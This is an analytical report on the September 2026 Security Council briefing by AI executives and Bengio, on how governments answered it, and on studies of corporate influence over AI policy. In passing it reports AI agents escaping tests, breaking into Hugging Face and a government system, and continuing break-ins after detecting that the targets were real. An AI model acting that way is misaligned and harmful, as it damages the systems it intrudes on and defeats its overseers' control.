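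Altman was more specific about government powers in May 2023, when he told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models and be able to revoke those licences. At the Security Council, Bengio asked for licences, while Altman is reported to have asked for standards. Governments can use a standard to measure a model, but they still need a law to stop one.

### Amodei's three proposals

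Amodei called AI the most important global security issue, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said that four years earlier it could barely write a line of code or solve a high school maths problem, and now it wrote most of the code at Anthropic. If progress continued for another year or two, or perhaps less, AI would reach what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. At the time of the Paris summit he had thought this possible by 2026 or 2027, so his new forecast was at most slightly later.

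The Council had no means of checking the claim about code. In October, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). The filing is better evidence than the briefing because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a filing, while a briefer faces none for exaggerating to the Security Council.

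Amodei's example of AI's benefits was a discovery Anthropic had announced hours before he spoke. The company said Claude had discovered a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of the best-known method for editing genes. Amodei told members that the system could potentially be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy, but described the finding as preliminary.

By early October nobody had established what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology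 team could not see them. Diplomats in the chamber heard about the discovery the day it was announced, before outside scientists could dispute it.

Amodei saw two main risks: misuse, for example by terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon, and models advancing beyond their developers' ability to control them. He thought governments should bring both risks to the Security Council and not leave them to economy or technology ministers. He said that AI, if managed badly, could even be "a risk to humanity as a whole".

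He proposed three areas for cooperation:

1. Narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. Systems of evaluation and verification, so that states could assess what frontier models can do and check whether others were keeping their commitments.
3. Common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with a system for notifying others of AI incidents that matter for global security.

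The first is the easiest to agree on, partly because it adds little to states' existing obligations. International law has forbidden them to develop biological weapons since the 1970s, whatever tools they use. A new agreement would add more if it required governments to make AI companies block requests for help developing such weapons, or to act against a company that released a model without safeguards. Negotiating one limit on AI may also make the next one easier for governments to negotiate.

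The second proposal is much harder. Unlike missiles, which inspectors can count, a model is a file that someone can copy, and its abilities depend on the tools and computing power people give it. Testing a model today may also reveal little about the version its developer trains next month. States would have to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable technology, or trust a method that confirms a fact about a model without revealing the model. For this reason, Bengio had asked the Council for better verification technology a year earlier.

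The third would decide which tests are accepted, so that governments could compare different laboratories' results. It was broader than Amodei's earlier calls for mandatory testing and enforced transparency because it covered the whole world, but common standards are mandatory only if governments require them.

### Anthropic's promise to the Council

Amodei also said that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and publishes its reports on the risks. He promised that the company would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each new technology it releases is safe.

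This was the clearest undertaking a company had given the Security Council, since Clark and LeCun had promised nothing. But members could do little to hold Anthropic to it, because the company decides how much slowing is necessary and outsiders would find it difficult to tell a delay for safety from an ordinary one.

The promise also covers only the technology that Anthropic releases. The four Claude incidents happened during tests, as did OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. A company could withhold every unsafe model from the public and still cause harm while finding out which models were unsafe. The Seoul commitments dealt with this better because they covered development as well as deployment.

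### Delangue on secrecy and fear

Delangue's main evidence was the July attack on Hugging Face, which he said showed the need for more transparency and for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosing AI incidents. He argued that companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely out of public view, and suggested that mandatory sharing of full agent traces could be one remedy.

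A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent did, including the commands it ran, the files it opened, the answers it received and often the text it wrote while deciding what to do next. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done on its own computers, but only OpenAI would have had the rest of the record, including how the agents got out of the test. With full traces, other companies could look for the same pattern in their own systems.

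Full traces would also help attackers, who could copy a method that worked, and they may contain passwords, customers' data or trade secrets. A rule could reduce some of these risks by delaying publication or sending the most sensitive parts only to governments and security teams. Delangue's proposal would still burden OpenAI and Anthropic much more than Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other developers' models.

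Delangue told members that the biggest risk was "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers might have better AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries might have far better AI than the rest. He proposed wider use of open-source AI tools to spread abilities, resources and control. LeCun had argued for open models in 2024 partly by playing down the danger. Delangue's argument was more persuasive because it started from a real attack.

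The attack does not entirely support his remedy. The agents belonged to an identifiable company, OpenAI, which could stop them and answer questions. If someone ran equally capable agents from a downloaded model, there might be no company to hand over the traces. But defenders who depend on a closed model have to accept its owner's terms, and the American order against foreign nationals had just shown how quickly those could change. Either way, Hugging Face benefits from wider use of open models, because developers share them on its website.

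Delangue also warned against fear-based stories about AI. He thought describing the systems as if they were people, or with science fiction imagery, frightened the public and should not drive decisions. Bengio had compared the agents to criminals earlier in the meeting, and Amodei had spoken of a country of geniuses. Zeng Yi had made a similar complaint about human-like language in 2023, though he also believed AI might cause human extinction.

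### What they asked for and what they offered

| Speaker | Asked of states | Offered for own organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Scientific Panel | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of incidents and a shared reporting system; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Had no AI company to commit |
| Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; fast reporting and classification of incidents; secure channels for sharing threats | A principle for all companies; no specific step by OpenAI reported |
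| Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI-made biological weapons; evaluation and verification; common tests and incident notification | Tests of every model, published risk reports, and a promise to slow down as much as necessary |
| Delangue, Hugging Face | Standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, possibly with mandatory sharing of traces; more use of open-source tools | No specific step reported |

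All four speakers wanted better reporting of incidents, but they would not have required the same reports. The break-in at Hugging Face, a private website that hosts AI models, shows how two of the proposals differ. Under Amodei's scheme, somebody would first have to decide whether the attack was significant for global security. If they decided it was not, other governments might never hear of it. Altman's system would place the attack in a category, and much would depend on who defined the categories and what each one required a company to do.

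Bengio's common definition would have to specify whether an accident during an internal test counts as an incident. The escape at OpenAI began as such an accident, and a definition limited to products already on sale would have excluded it, along with Anthropic's four cases. Delangue's rule would produce the most information, since investigators would receive the agents' full records as well as the company's summary.

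Incident reporting was also the subject on which the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had moved closest together. The Center on International Cooperation described a narrow deal between them on AI incidents that same week, although their representatives took opposite positions on global governance in the Security Council.

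## How governments answered the chief executives

Amodei asked the Security Council for common global standards and repeated his call for slower development. Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States at the same meeting, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He also said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, 尚 and 谭 reported. The United States, which had more power over Anthropic and OpenAI than any other government, had rejected much of what their chief executives wanted.

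### Washington and Beijing

American officials had already given their answer several times before the executives spoke. On 25 June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global framework for AI at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply alliance. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead. Helberg argued that a country should not try to control every layer of the technology within its own borders, and should measure its independence by whether it can contribute to future breakthroughs. A government that follows this advice will probably go on buying many of its chips and models from American companies.

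Donald Trump repeated the refusal before the General Assembly on 22 September, the day before the briefing. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in". But he also said that his government would watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His remarks left room for American rules on American companies, but he objected to other countries helping to set them.

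China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position in the Council. He warned against major powers using their dominance in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and called the technology "a shared asset for all humanity". China also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight, and asked for more cooperation on open-source AI, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also noted that China did not oppose international oversight within the UN.

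Fu's position suited Chinese companies fairly well. DeepSeek already gives its models away, so it would lose much less from open-source cooperation than OpenAI or Anthropic would. UN oversight would also give Beijing some say over American developers, which it now lacks. A harder test of China's position would be whether Beijing let foreign experts examine an unreleased Chinese model, as Amodei's verification proposal might require.

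Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The United States differed sharply from France and Britain, but its position was closer to those of some governments outside the Western group. Argentina's president promised the General Assembly that he would not regulate in advance, and Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

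### The other permanent members

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, said that companies' ability to build more capable AI must advance in step with people's ability to understand, evaluate and control its risks. Altman had made a similar point to members about needing strong evidence of safety before building a system, but Barrot differed on who should act. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

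Britain's foreign secretary said that governments had to make sure AI was safe and AI companies were transparent, and had to get better at preventing accidents. The foreign secretary argued that countries would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place. This was a change from 2023, when Sunak had argued against a rush to regulate, but Britain still had no AI law of its own.

The Russian deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, agreed that people must keep control of what AI does. He wanted talks between governments to be inclusive and to proceed by consensus, which would let any participant, including Russia, block an agreement. Neither Lepkin nor Kratsios would have let an international body supervise a company, though their reasons were very different.

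### Pakistan, Liberia and the other elected members

The Council's ten elected members in September 2026 were Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. They received much less attention than the permanent members. 尚 and 谭, for instance, reported what all five permanent members said but quoted none of the elected members.

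Pakistan sent its deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar. He took the calls for a slower pace seriously, but he feared that a few governments or firms could end up deciding who gets to use AI. Jahangir and Hendrix quote him as saying that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

Dar's warning applies more to some ways of slowing down than to others. If governments delayed the training of more powerful models but left everyone free to use the existing ones, a hospital in Lahore would lose nothing it already had. Restricting who may use the newest models is much closer to gatekeeping. The American order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models was such a restriction, imposed without any international agreement. A rule on pacing might even help Pakistan if it guaranteed access and gave countries without frontier developers a vote on when the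 pause should end.

Of the members whose replies were reported, Dar came closest to treating the executives as experts whose warning deserved an answer. He also treated them as owners of something Pakistan needed. These views are compatible, because a government can believe a company about the danger of its next model and still suspect that the company would benefit from the remedy.

Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, focused more on the Council's own role. He said it could not wait for a total collapse before organising a collective defence, because technology that affects warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", The News International reported. Russia had doubted in 2023 that AI was within the Council's purview. Brown also wanted governments to avoid both too much and too little regulation, especially where AI is connected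 to cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but this gives companies little idea of what Liberia would require of them.

The table sorts the reported replies by how each speaker treated the companies.

| Council member | Reported position on 23 September | Treatment of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No pause and no drift toward global governance | Businesses to keep free of international control |
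| China | AI as a shared asset; public oversight of companies; more open-source cooperation | Actors to regulate and holders of technology to share |
| France | Capabilities in step with control; common rules within the UN | Actors to regulate |
| United Kingdom | Transparent companies, with regulation in place before the full benefits | Actors to regulate |
| Russia | Human control, decided by each state; talks between governments | Actors to regulate at home, with no part in the talks |
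| Pakistan | Calls to slow down are serious but must not limit access | Experts to heed and holders of technology to share |
| Liberia | AI within the Council's remit; neither too much regulation nor too little | No distinct role reported |

The reports by 尚 and 谭, The News International, and Jahangir and Hendrix give no Council replies from the remaining eight members, but other statements show where some of them stood. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the Congolese prime minister, supported a fund to build capacity when she addressed the General Assembly on the day of the briefing, which puts her country among those that mainly wanted a share of the technology. Panama's foreign minister had asked the Council a year earlier for independent audits of private AI, which is a demand for regulation.

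Denmark, France and Greece supported a statement that Slovenia initiated on 31 December 2025, as its two years on the Council ended. The four governments recalled the Council's main responsibility for peace and security and urged UN members and other stakeholders to work together to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". They avoided taking a position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, attributed the careful wording to divisions over whether the Council should have any role in governing it. The statement is weak evidence of how Denmark or Greece regarded three chief executives nine months later, and there is even less evidence for Bahrain, Colombia, Latvia and Somalia.

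Even so, the tone had changed since 2023, when nobody raised Anthropic's commercial interest. China was already asking for companies to take more responsibility, so most of the change came from France and Britain. The summer's break-ins are a likely reason, since governments that had worried about AI developers in general now had a series of specific accidents for which known companies were responsible.

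### Companies in the General Assembly debate

Several leaders criticised the companies more harshly in the General Assembly than any member reportedly did in the Council. On 22 September, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said that failing to address the regulation of big technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission".

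The next day, the heads of three AI companies came to the UN and spoke alongside the Panel's co-chair. This only partly answered Lula's complaint, because he wanted regulation and a briefing puts the companies under no obligation to the UN.

Emmanuel Macron asked for the ability to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He wanted every region to have its own computing power, language models and AI industry, and to be able to independently examine the systems it uses. This was nearly the opposite of Helberg's advice in June. Macron also said that France intended to compete in building frontier models, so his government would both oversee AI companies and compete with them. A day after he warned against relying on a few private actors, his foreign minister chaired a meeting at which three of the four invited speakers ran AI companies.

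António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. "The danger is technology without accountability," he said. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, pointed instead to existing rules, particularly the Hiroshima Process, under which companies report on themselves. Lee Jae-myung of South Korea listed companies among the partners in a planned global AI hub, alongside development banks, universities and international organisations.

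All of these leaders spoke on 22 September, the day before the briefing, so they were not replying to the executives. The representatives of Barbados, Nigeria and South Africa spoke on 24 September and could have been. In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, they talked about states and the technology and barely mentioned the companies. Mia Mottley of Barbados and Ronald Lamola of South Africa wanted a say in the rules. Lamola also asked for more of Africa's minerals to be processed at home, which would give African countries a larger share of the money in the supply chain.

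Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, came closest to answering the previous day's warnings. Delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, he rejected "paranoia" and listed areas where AI could help, such as health care and education. He did not say whose paranoia he meant. If he meant the executives', he was rejecting their account of the danger while still wanting the kind of technology they sell.

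Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report from 30 September, shows that developing countries were still pressing for a larger role in setting the rules after the leaders had left. Most of them had been left out of the earlier summits. The briefing did not change that, because it gave three more companies a chance to speak but no additional governments.

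### Why American companies asked for what Washington refused

Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, contrasted Trump's speech with Altman and Amodei's upcoming trip to the same organisation to ask for oversight. This was a strange position for two American companies, because an industry usually goes abroad with its government's support and asks for fewer rules.

Competition with China explains much of the disagreement between the companies and the Trump administration. An American law can slow OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it does not apply to a model that a Chinese company trains in China. If the executives believe that everyone should be more careful, they need rules that also bind their foreign competitors, and only an agreement between states can provide those. The administration sees an American lead and expects that an international body would give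 other countries, including China, a way to reduce it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether common rules would protect that lead.

The companies also had more ordinary reasons. One international test costs less than a separate test in each country, and a foreign bank or ministry may find it easier to buy a model that has passed a standard its own government helped write. OpenAI and Anthropic also needed to repair their reputations after their agents had broken into other people's computers over the summer.

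News coverage made the disagreement look larger than it was. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the heads of AI firms as pleading with the UN to set controls on their technology. Bengio did ask for licences, but he does not run an AI company. Altman asked for common ways to measure models and secure channels for sharing warnings, both of which governments could set up without giving any international body power over a company. Kratsios objected to dialogue turning into governance, but not to dialogue itself. Amodei's proposal for verification was harder to reconcile with American policy, because it would let other states check what American models can do.

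The companies and the administration mostly agreed on trade. Kratsios had offered in 2025 to help American firms export complete packages of AI, and Helberg's argument against building everything at home would bring those firms customers. The executives were asking for an addition to that policy.

Other governments can still cite the executives. A French or Brazilian minister who wants compulsory testing can answer American complaints by pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves asked for common tests, but cannot make the United States take part.

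### No Council text

By early December 2026, the briefing had not visibly led to a Council resolution or a statement by its president. American policy made both unlikely, since the United States could block either. A text acceptable to both Kratsios and Fu would have had to contain very little about who should govern AI.

On 11 September the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The talks had reportedly been tense, partly because of new wording about technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The executives spoke twelve days later, so their remarks cannot have prompted that wording.

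The Council discussed AI again on 24 November, in a meeting on how AI and drones are changing war. Global Issues reported that Guterres told ambassadors "killer robots must have no place in our future". Pakistan wanted decisions about nuclear weapons to remain strictly under human control and asked for guardrails to curb an arms race. Its envoy said today's wars were becoming "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting", according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

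The Council had been concerned about these issues for longer than about runaway agents. Guterres had called for a ban on some autonomous weapons in 2023, and that campaign did not depend on Altman or Amodei. The November discussion was also mainly about what armed forces do with AI, whereas the executives had described what their own systems might do without instruction. The later meeting is therefore poor evidence that the briefing had an effect.

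### The American and Chinese arrangement on incidents

The Center on International Cooperation named a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents as one of the week's main developments. Trump was due to meet Xi in New York a few days after the briefing. All four briefers had asked for better incident reporting, so the deal was closer to their requests than anything else that happened at the time.

It is still hard to credit the chief executives with the deal. Officials usually prepare agreements between two such rivals well before their leaders meet, so a speech on Wednesday is unlikely to have produced one by the weekend. The summer's accidents could easily have persuaded both the governments and the companies that they needed a way to warn one another. If so, the accidents led to both the briefing and the deal, and neither caused the other.

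A deal of this kind also depends on the companies, even if only governments are parties to it. The US government cannot warn China about an escaped agent it doesn't know about. According to a headline in The News International, Australia said it had learned of an OpenAI agent's entry into a government system only months later. Unless each government makes its developers report quickly, its warning may reach the other only after the damage is done.

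The arrangement shows that the United States would accept sharing information with one rival as an equal, without a vote by other countries or a new institution. But an AI agent that escapes in California or Hangzhou can enter a hospital's computers in Nairobi, and a deal between two governments gives Kenya and other countries no right to a warning.

### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. They asked for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and wanted governments to explore creating an international institution. The Norwegian government said 22 leaders supported the call at its launch.

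The 22 leaders called for common standards two days before the executives' briefing, so the briefing cannot have prompted their call. Altman and Amodei also asked for common standards, and the leaders' call may have made it easier for them to do so, but a shared interest in testing goes back at least to Bletchley. Finland and Norway did not sit on the Council, and neither is home to a leading developer.

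The appeal is more demanding than the companies' Seoul commitments, which allowed a developer to say that outsiders took no part in assessing its models. Independent evaluation before release would close that gap. Governments that support it would have to persuade the United States or keep untested models out of their own markets. They could do the second without anyone's permission, but small countries may hesitate to be the only ones without a new model.

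### Britain's Manchester Compact

During the General Assembly, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would make AI central to his country's G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global principles and standards. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, Brazil, India and South Africa.

Burnham gave more detail on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that people must always keep control.

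A connection between this policy and the briefing is plausible but unproven. Incident disclosure and independent checks resemble what the briefers requested, and Britain's foreign secretary heard them in the Council. But Britain has wanted to lead on AI since it called the Council's first meeting on the subject in 2023, and Finland and Norway had already proposed independent evaluation. The same policy could well have emerged without the briefing.

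The G20's advantage is that it includes the two leading AI powers and is small enough to negotiate. But it decides by consensus, so Burnham faces the same American objection that France faced in the Council. African states have a collective seat through the African Union, but Barbados has no seat, so the G20 would not meet Mottley's demand for rules that every state has had a chance to shape.

Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026). That order gives the United States considerable influence over British law. If the United States delays the compact, British companies and American companies operating in Britain will wait longer for binding rules, even though Parliament could pass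 them on its own.

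## What states can learn from a company's warning

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 why it should listen to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face: "We cannot ignore them because they are right" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Britain runs an institute that tests frontier models, so Miliband had some independent grounds for this judgement. Most governments have no such institute and have to decide how far to believe a quasi-expert, someone they treat as a source of technical knowledge but who also has a stake in the decision.

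### Experts who own what they study

The best-known account in political science of how specialists influence governments is Peter Haas's introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* (Haas, 1992). Haas argued that when a problem is technical and uncertain, a government's view of its own interests can depend on how specialists describe the problem. He called the influential groups epistemic communities. Their members have recognised expertise in a field and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. The scientists who persuaded governments that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer are a standard example.

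AI companies' speakers fit only part of this description. LeCun and Amodei made their names as researchers, but company speakers do not share beliefs about cause and effect. Clark warned the Council about biological weapons in 2023, while LeCun compared AI's dangers to those of textbooks in 2024. They also work for competing firms, so a policy that helps one may hurt another. The Scientific Panel is closer to Haas's description.

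Haas also treated control over knowledge as a form of power, and this applies more directly to the companies. Anthropic owns the model it describes to governments and decides who else may examine it before release, whereas nobody owned the atmosphere that ozone scientists studied, so their opponents could take their own measurements. The research on epistemic communities offers little guidance on such a case because most of it focuses narrowly on groups of scientists, as Cross (2013) pointed out in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*.

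### Reasons to hear them

The best reason to invite the companies is still that they know things outsiders don't. For example, only Anthropic could report that its models had continued their 2026 break-ins after detecting signs that the targets were real. A Council that heard only from academics would have had to guess at this.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues worry about corporate influence, but their 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* calls some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing.

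Companies can also report a new danger sooner than scientific journals can. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to American federal agencies. Of the research articles cited in the comments, 41.9% were preprints that had not been peer reviewed when cited. Journals or conferences later published 401 of the 921 different preprints. AI policymakers therefore already rely on research that reviewers have not checked, and a company sees its own test results before anyone has written a preprint about them.

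Critics can also quote a company's public warning. At the September briefing, Bengio told members that the companies "admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Such an admission is stronger evidence than praise for a product, because it can drive away the speaker's customers and invite regulation. Critics could not have accused Anthropic of dropping its promise to pause if the company had not made that promise in public.

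### Which dangers reach the agenda

Wei and colleagues asked policy experts how the AI industry influences government. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States, and did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Participants in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Participants named direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence over academics in ten.

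One AI ethics researcher said that focusing on text and image generators lets military, police and surveillance uses of AI go ignored. The unions that wrote to Sunak before the Bletchley summit similarly complained that remote dangers were drawing attention away from harm to workers. An executive can describe one danger accurately and still mislead a government about what to prioritize if nobody is there to describe the others.

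Companies can also influence the choice of remedy. International relations scholars use the term "private authority" for cases where a private body makes rules that others follow. The political scientist Jessica Green distinguishes authority that governments delegate from authority that private actors build themselves by persuading others to adopt their rules. Anthropic's safety policy is an example of the second kind, since other developers later published similar policies. One think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that announcements like these essentially set the agenda for regulation.

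Some people want governments to delegate as well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers. Developers would join voluntarily, and those certified would get some protection from lawsuits. Such bodies could hire technical staff more easily than a ministry can, but they could also come to depend on the developers they certify, which would matter more than a company's brief appearance at the Security Council.

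### Burdens on rivals

The classic theory of regulatory capture, associated with the economist George Stigler, is that established firms want strict rules to keep out competitors. On this theory, a chief executive who asks for regulation deserves more suspicion than one who opposes it.

A majority of the experts in the 2024 interviews thought industry influence could lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. An economist said the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs billions of dollars, since the cost already keeps most firms out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades.

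According to a former congressional staff member, large companies may want governments to make their existing practices compulsory, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. The common tests that Amodei requested could have this effect. If governments copied Anthropic's own tests, Anthropic would have little new to do, whereas an open-model developer might have to build a testing department. The tests could still be a good idea, but this would be a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write them.

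An accusation of capture can also serve a company. A post on the forum LessWrong uses the term *reverse regulatory capture* for a company opposing a rule by claiming that its competitors wrote it. Wei and colleagues cite 2023 statements by LeCun and Delangue as examples of capture accusations that seem to serve corporate interests. Both men later briefed the Security Council and asked it to support open models.

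### Prestige

Experts in seven of the 17 interviews were concerned about status. One of them, from a European think tank, said politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" and may adopt that person's views to gain that closeness. Another described executives who dismiss outside experts as outdated and claim only "the builders" understand AI.

News coverage can add to this prestige. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of New York Times coverage in which 67% of the quotes came from people at commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society. The newspaper also tended to describe people from the industry as experts, and campaigners as sceptics.

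Prestige probably matters more in a summit photograph than in a technical committee. It may help explain why France invited chief executives to the Council rather than the engineers who investigated the summer's break-ins. An engineer could have answered more detailed questions about how the agents got out.

### What studies of corporate influence have measured

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that goes against the public interest. By that definition, no briefing has captured the Security Council, because none has led it to adopt an AI policy. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy reflected capture in early 2024. The study covers only the United States, and its sample was small and not random, so the counts show what informed people worried about, not how often it happened.

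Birhane and colleagues read 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, looking for 27 methods of corporate capture. They found 249 instances. The most common were influence over public debate and evasion or disputed readings of the law. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires light regulation.

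These are LeCun's and Vance's arguments much more than Clark's or Amodei's, so the study is better evidence about companies that reassure governments than about companies that warn them. It also counts what reporters wrote about contentious events, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture takes place. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than their data support.

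The comments to American agencies provide a more direct test of the theory that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues extracted the citations with an AI model that was about 80% accurate on most types, and compared comments of equal length. Government bodies, universities, trade associations and campaign groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

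Companies may still have an information advantage. The researchers excluded reports that commenters attached to their submissions, and a company's most valuable knowledge may not appear in any citable document. In nine of the 2024 interviews, experts said that companies manage information, mostly by withholding it. Only one mentioned companies overwhelming officials with too much. The two studies therefore agree fairly well that officials should worry more about what AI companies leave out than about how much they send.

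Tran and colleagues also use the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between an issue advocate, who brings evidence for a preferred policy, and an honest broker, who sets out a wider range of options. Clark advocated testing in 2023 and LeCun advocated open models. Both were legitimate contributions, but the Council had nobody whose job was to lay out the options that neither company wanted.

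### How much a free statement can convey

An executive who exaggerates at the UN faces no direct penalty, and most members cannot check the claim. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much it can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things. The model is not about AI, so applying it to briefings here is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

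Suppose the severity of a danger, *s*, lies between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Only the company knows *s*. It sends the state a message, and the state then chooses a response, *y*. The state's loss is (*y* − *s*)², so it wants a response that matches the severity. The company's loss is (*y* − *s* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. If *b* is 0.05, the company wants a response 0.05 stronger than the state does, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals.

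The company cannot credibly report an exact severity. If the state believed whatever it heard, a company that knew the severity was 0.50 would report 0.55 to get the response it prefers. The state would expect this and subtract 0.05, and the company would then have a reason to add more. Only reports of broad categories can be credible, because exaggerating by a whole category would bring a stronger response than even the company wants.

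With a bias of 0.05, the company can send at most three credible messages:

- "Mild" covers severities from 0 to 0.133.
- "Serious" covers 0.133 to 0.467.
- "Grave" covers 0.467 to 1.

The state responds to each message with the midpoint of its range, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. These boundaries work because a company exactly on one of them has no preference between the messages on either side. At a severity of 0.133 it wants a response of 0.183, which is 0.117 away from both 0.067 and 0.300. Below that severity it prefers saying "mild" to saying "serious", and above it prefers "serious".

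This condition makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2. Three ranges with widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 fill the scale. A fourth message is impossible, because even if the lowest range had no width, the other three would need widths of at least 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1.

A grave warning is therefore the vaguest of the three messages. It covers more than half the scale, a range four times as wide as that of "mild". The state knows that this company likes strong responses, so it learns most when the company says there is little to fear. The messages are still useful, because they reduce the state's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016.

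If the company wants a weaker response than the state does, the ranges reverse and a grave warning becomes the most precise message.

| Response the company wants, compared with the state | Most messages possible | Ranges of severity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 stronger | 3 | 0 to 0.133; 0.133 to 0.467; 0.467 to 1 |
| 0.05 weaker | 3 | 0 to 0.533; 0.533 to 0.867; 0.867 to 1 |
| 0.10 stronger | 2 | 0 to 0.3; 0.3 to 1 |
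| 0.25 stronger or weaker | 1 | 0 to 1 |

At a bias of 0.25, the state learns nothing from the company's statement. If the scale were split into two ranges, the second would have to be wider than the first by 1, the length of the whole scale, so the first would have no width. The state does best to respond as it would have without the statement.

On this reasoning, the Council learned rather little from the reassurance that LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, gave in 2024, because Meta wanted light rules and would have reassured members whether the danger was small or substantial. If he had said that the danger was grave, members would have had good reason to pay attention.

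### What the model leaves out

The model is harder to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI because it assumes that the state knows the size and direction of the company's bias. A company may want strong rules for downloadable models and weak ones for its own. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A diplomat who doesn't know whether a grave warning reflects the company's public or private position cannot tell how precise it is.

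In the model, the company also knows how severe the danger is, but actual developers do not fully understand their own systems. A sincere executive can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

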